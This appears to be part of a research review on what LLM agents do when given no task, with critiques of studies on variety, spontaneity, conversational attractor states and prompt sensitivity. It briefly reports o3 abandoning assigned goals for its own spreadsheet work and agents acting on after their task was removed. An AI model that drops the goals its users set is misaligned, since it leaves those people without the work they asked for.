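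Six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher. GPT-5.5 had added this rule while writing the simulator's code, and the researchers did not know about it. A checklist of discoveries written by the designers, like those used to measure coverage in text games, would have left it out.

The experiment compares thirty hours of experience with none, so it doesn't show that agents with a wider range of activities learned more, or that agents learn more from free activity than they would from thirty hours of assigned practice.

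### Agents with only a notebook

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) studied six models that had no world to act in, only a store of notes and a way to message a human operator, who replied briefly. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle it wrote a private note that started the next one.

The prompt described the model as "an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" and let it do what it wanted. The program also compared each cycle's reflections with earlier ones and warned the agent when they became too similar. Both the prompt and the warnings encouraged variety, although the warnings rarely appeared in runs this short.

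Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one project run, o3 spent all ten cycles on ant-inspired algorithms, starting with an outline and ending with a simulation script it could not execute. In one experimental run, Gemini incorrectly predicted its first action in the next cycle. In another run, Opus moved from the Ship of Theseus to Conway's Game of Life, Gödel's theorems, theories of consciousness, chaos and game theory.

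That Opus run covered far more topics than the o3 run, but under Szeider's labels each run counts as doing one thing. So many runs may also have turned inward partly because an agent with only notes and an operator has little else to investigate. The operator's replies may have mattered too. In the Gemini run described above, the agent asked about its purpose, and the operator told it that it was there for unguided exploration.

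Szeider had all six models rate every run's history for how much experience the agent had, on a ten-point scale from none to full human-level consciousness. Agreement was low, with a correlation of 0.23. For the same histories, GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 6.9. A model judge's score can therefore depend more on the judge than on the run. Szeider gives no agreement figure for sorting the runs into the three patterns, so we don't know whether other raters would sort them the same way.

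### Three levels of variety

Suppose we pick a random moment from a collection of equally long runs. Let $A$ be the activity at that moment, $R$ the run it comes from and $M$ the model. The total entropy of activities then splits into three parts:

$$H(A) = \underbrace{H(A \mid R)}_{\text{within runs}} + \underbrace{H(A \mid M) - H(A \mid R)}_{\text{between runs of a model}} + \underbrace{H(A) - H(A \mid M)}_{\text{between models}}.$$

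The four invented collections below each contain two runs by model X and two by model Y. Each letter stands for an activity, and each run divides its time evenly among its listed activities.

| Runs by X | Runs by Y | Within runs | Between runs of a model | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD, ABCD | ABCD, ABCD | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| AB, CD | AB, CD | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| AB, AB | CD, CD | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
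| A, B | C, D | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The total is 2 bits in each collection. Pooling all the transcripts would show the same wide range of activities each time, even though each agent in the last collection did only one thing. An average cumulative curve shows how many labels each agent reached, but not whether different agents reached the same ones. If thirteen agents reach ten labels each, they may all have reached the same ten or covered the whole list between them.

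The island experiment provides evidence at all three levels. Its evidence is strongest on differences between runs, because thirteen agents started from identical conditions. Small random differences in what a model writes can grow when the agent saves the text and rereads it every hour. This may have happened with agent 12's note about jumping.

We can't measure variety within a run from Szeider's labels, because each run has only one label. The total entropy of the labels is 1.54 bits, of which 0.57 comes from differences between runs of the same model and 0.97 from differences between models. The model therefore seems to be the main influence, but three runs per model are very few. If we shuffled the 18 labels among the runs at random, the part between models would still average about 0.55 bits.

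A simpler check is to shuffle the pattern labels across runs. By chance, three or more of the six models would then have three matching runs only about 1% of the time, so the models probably do differ. The 1% figure is a little too low, because Szeider defined the patterns after seeing the runs.

### Repeated tasks and answered messages

Smaller models can be much more repetitive. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) had Qwen3-4B invent a task at the start of each run, solve it with code and save notes for the next run. Its tasks included writing a calculator, a password generator, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs for detecting square numbers. Although the tasks have different names, nearly all of them are short programming exercises typical of beginners' courses, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute them to the model's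 training data.

Some of the repetition came from poor record-keeping. When the agent did not record that it had finished a task, or saved the result without the task, it often proposed the same task again. Its choices were most diverse when the researchers encouraged it to save the task, the action and the outcome together. The study is qualitative and gives no repetition rates, so it does not show how much of the repetition came from poor record-keeping.

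In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) measured initiative rather than variety. They ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks with a limited computation budget. The agents had no assigned tasks, but the set-up was meant to make them work to stay in operation. They wrote music, essays and games. One sold a book for five dollars, and another composed more than a thousand pieces of music.

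Masumori and colleagues classified about 10,500 of the agents' chat messages. They counted a message as a reaction if someone had written to the agent within the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. Spontaneous messages were rare at first. In late April the researchers removed an instruction that the agent had no independent goals, removed its habit of staying silent when idle, and described the agent as artificial life. Spontaneous activity then rose steeply and came to dominate. The researchers made other changes during the run and say they can't separate the effect of the new wording from a change that emerged by itself.

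The 15-minute rule also makes the result depend on how busy the chat is. Suppose incoming messages arrive at random, $\lambda$ per hour on average. An agent's unrelated remark will be counted as a reaction with probability

$$1 - e^{-\lambda/4},$$

which is 22% with one incoming message an hour and 95% with twelve. When the total volume of messages fell in May, the share of spontaneous ones could have stayed high for this reason alone. "Spontaneous" also doesn't mean that nothing prompted the message, because a timer woke the agents at intervals.

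### Where long conversations end up

Two models talking to each other can also settle into a pattern. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic report on conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. More than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in exchanges of symbols.

Ko and Geiping had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its content, then subtracted the average for the topic, which left mostly the manner of arguing. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards a region typical of that model. The same happened when the agents had no side to defend, and selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with different random seeds.

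One of the published measures is weaker evidence than it looks. The separation score for model $A$ divides the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model, $B$, by the spread $W$ of its own final replies. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation. But that average squared distance equals the two spreads plus the squared distance between the two centres $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, so

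$$S(A) = \frac{W(A) + W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W(A)} = 1 + \frac{W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W(A)}.$$

The score cannot fall below 1, and two models whose replies were spread over exactly the same region would both score 2. Four of the eight published scores are below 2. The repeated debates and the differences in style are better evidence. Claude Haiku, for example, commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models.

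When different models debated each other, the distance between their final replies was on average 23.6% smaller than when each debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most towards its partners and Claude Haiku the least. Where a model ends up therefore depends partly on which model it talks to. The researchers assigned the topics and told the models to debate, so the results describe how models talk and are only indirect evidence of what they would choose to do.

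### How stable are the results?

The public-service experiment, in which most agents without a task read files and wrote nothing, is the best check on whether behavior changes with prompt wording or between repeated runs. Agents produced a file or set themselves a task in 0% of open-ended runs with Gemma 3 12B and up to 90% with Apertus 8B, with the other models in between. Kozachek and Srivastava then reworded the prompts for two of the ten models without changing the meaning. Under every new wording, any files Llama 3.1 8B wrote were generic, and any that Qwen2.5 7B wrote agreed with the records.

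The rates were much less stable. Llama produced something in 30% to 100% of its runs, depending on the wording and the scenario. In one scenario, Qwen stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of its runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. Each rewording's figure comes from only ten runs, and the original prompt's from fifteen.

Such swings can also occur when the prompt stays the same. When Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one condition with the same prompt, Llama's rate rose from 53% to 100%. The models ranked similarly both times, with a correlation of 0.85, and nine of the ten kept their most frequent outcome, although the researchers had to replace one model with its successor. It is safer to claim that "when Llama writes a file, it is usually a generic one" than to claim how often Llama writes.

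The surroundings also matter. The models ranked similarly by how often they produced something in the public-service folders and in a nearly empty one, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was only 0.19 for how often they read the available records, but the nearly empty folder had just two such files.

In the same experiments, labels for what an agent did were more reliable than judgments of whether it was worth doing. Four people who labelled agents' actions in the nearly empty folder reached an agreement of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When practitioners rated how substantial a run's written output was, agreement was 0.36 between two people and 0.41 between a person and a model.

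An agent can also reach a high activity count by dropping each activity as soon as it becomes difficult. In AI Village, a project in which several models each control a computer and share a chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 online games while GPT-5 kept struggling with Minesweeper. According to AI Digest's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, this wasn't really a strategic choice by Gemini. These agents had been asked to play games, but an agent without a task could raise its count in the same way.

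For one week in AI Village, AI Digest (2025) let the agents choose their own goals but suggested that they not all pick the same one. In a later week, AI Digest asked them to pick something entirely new. The goals therefore differed between agents and between the two weeks partly because the models followed instructions.

### A model's disposition, or its training and prompt?

The stable patterns may be dispositions of the model, meaning tendencies that persist across runs, wordings and surroundings. GPT-5 and o3 turned to projects in all six of their runs, and Opus 4.7 kept its wide range without the character file. If so, knowing the model helps predict what an agent will do when it has no instructions left to follow, whatever the origin of the tendency.

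The patterns may instead come from the training text and the prompt. Szeider favours this reading and considers training on human writing the most plausible explanation for the models' reflections about themselves. Nachkov and colleagues' list of beginners' programs fits it well, as do the island's basketball, bowling and constellations, which a model would have met many times in its training text. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the agents learned things about an unfamiliar world that helped them later. That is good evidence of learning, but an agent can learn new physics while playing a game it knows from its training text.

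Some activity may not reflect a preference. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) interrupted agents partway through text games and online shopping and replaced their task description with "xxxx". The agents often kept acting, sometimes after acknowledging that they had no usable task. They could still see their earlier steps, so they could continue without making a new choice. An island agent that reads its notes every hour and lays out another pattern may be doing something similar.

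The two readings are largely compatible, since a model's dispositions come from its training, but they differ in how far we should expect a pattern to carry over. Habits can disappear with the next version of a model. The AI Village review of 2025 reports that o3 regularly abandoned its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets and that GPT-5.2 had not. A result about language models in general, or even about one company's models, can therefore go out of date quickly.

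Memory complicates both readings, because a long-running agent's behavior may also depend on its history. In OpenLife, the agents ran on several different models, but the output they produced on their own was hard to tell apart in early April. It became easier to tell apart by mid-May. The agents' accumulated notes may explain this change, but the researchers were also changing the system during that time.

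Swapping the notes would help separate these influences. Researchers could give agent 12's files to GPT-5.5, and give a fresh copy of Opus 4.7 the same files without the false note about jumping. If GPT-5.5 also began laying a new figure every hour, the habit would come from the notes. If the fresh copy of Opus began to climb, that would mean agent 12 stayed in a narrow range of places because of one bad measurement, and its range would tell us little about what Opus 4.7 tends to do.
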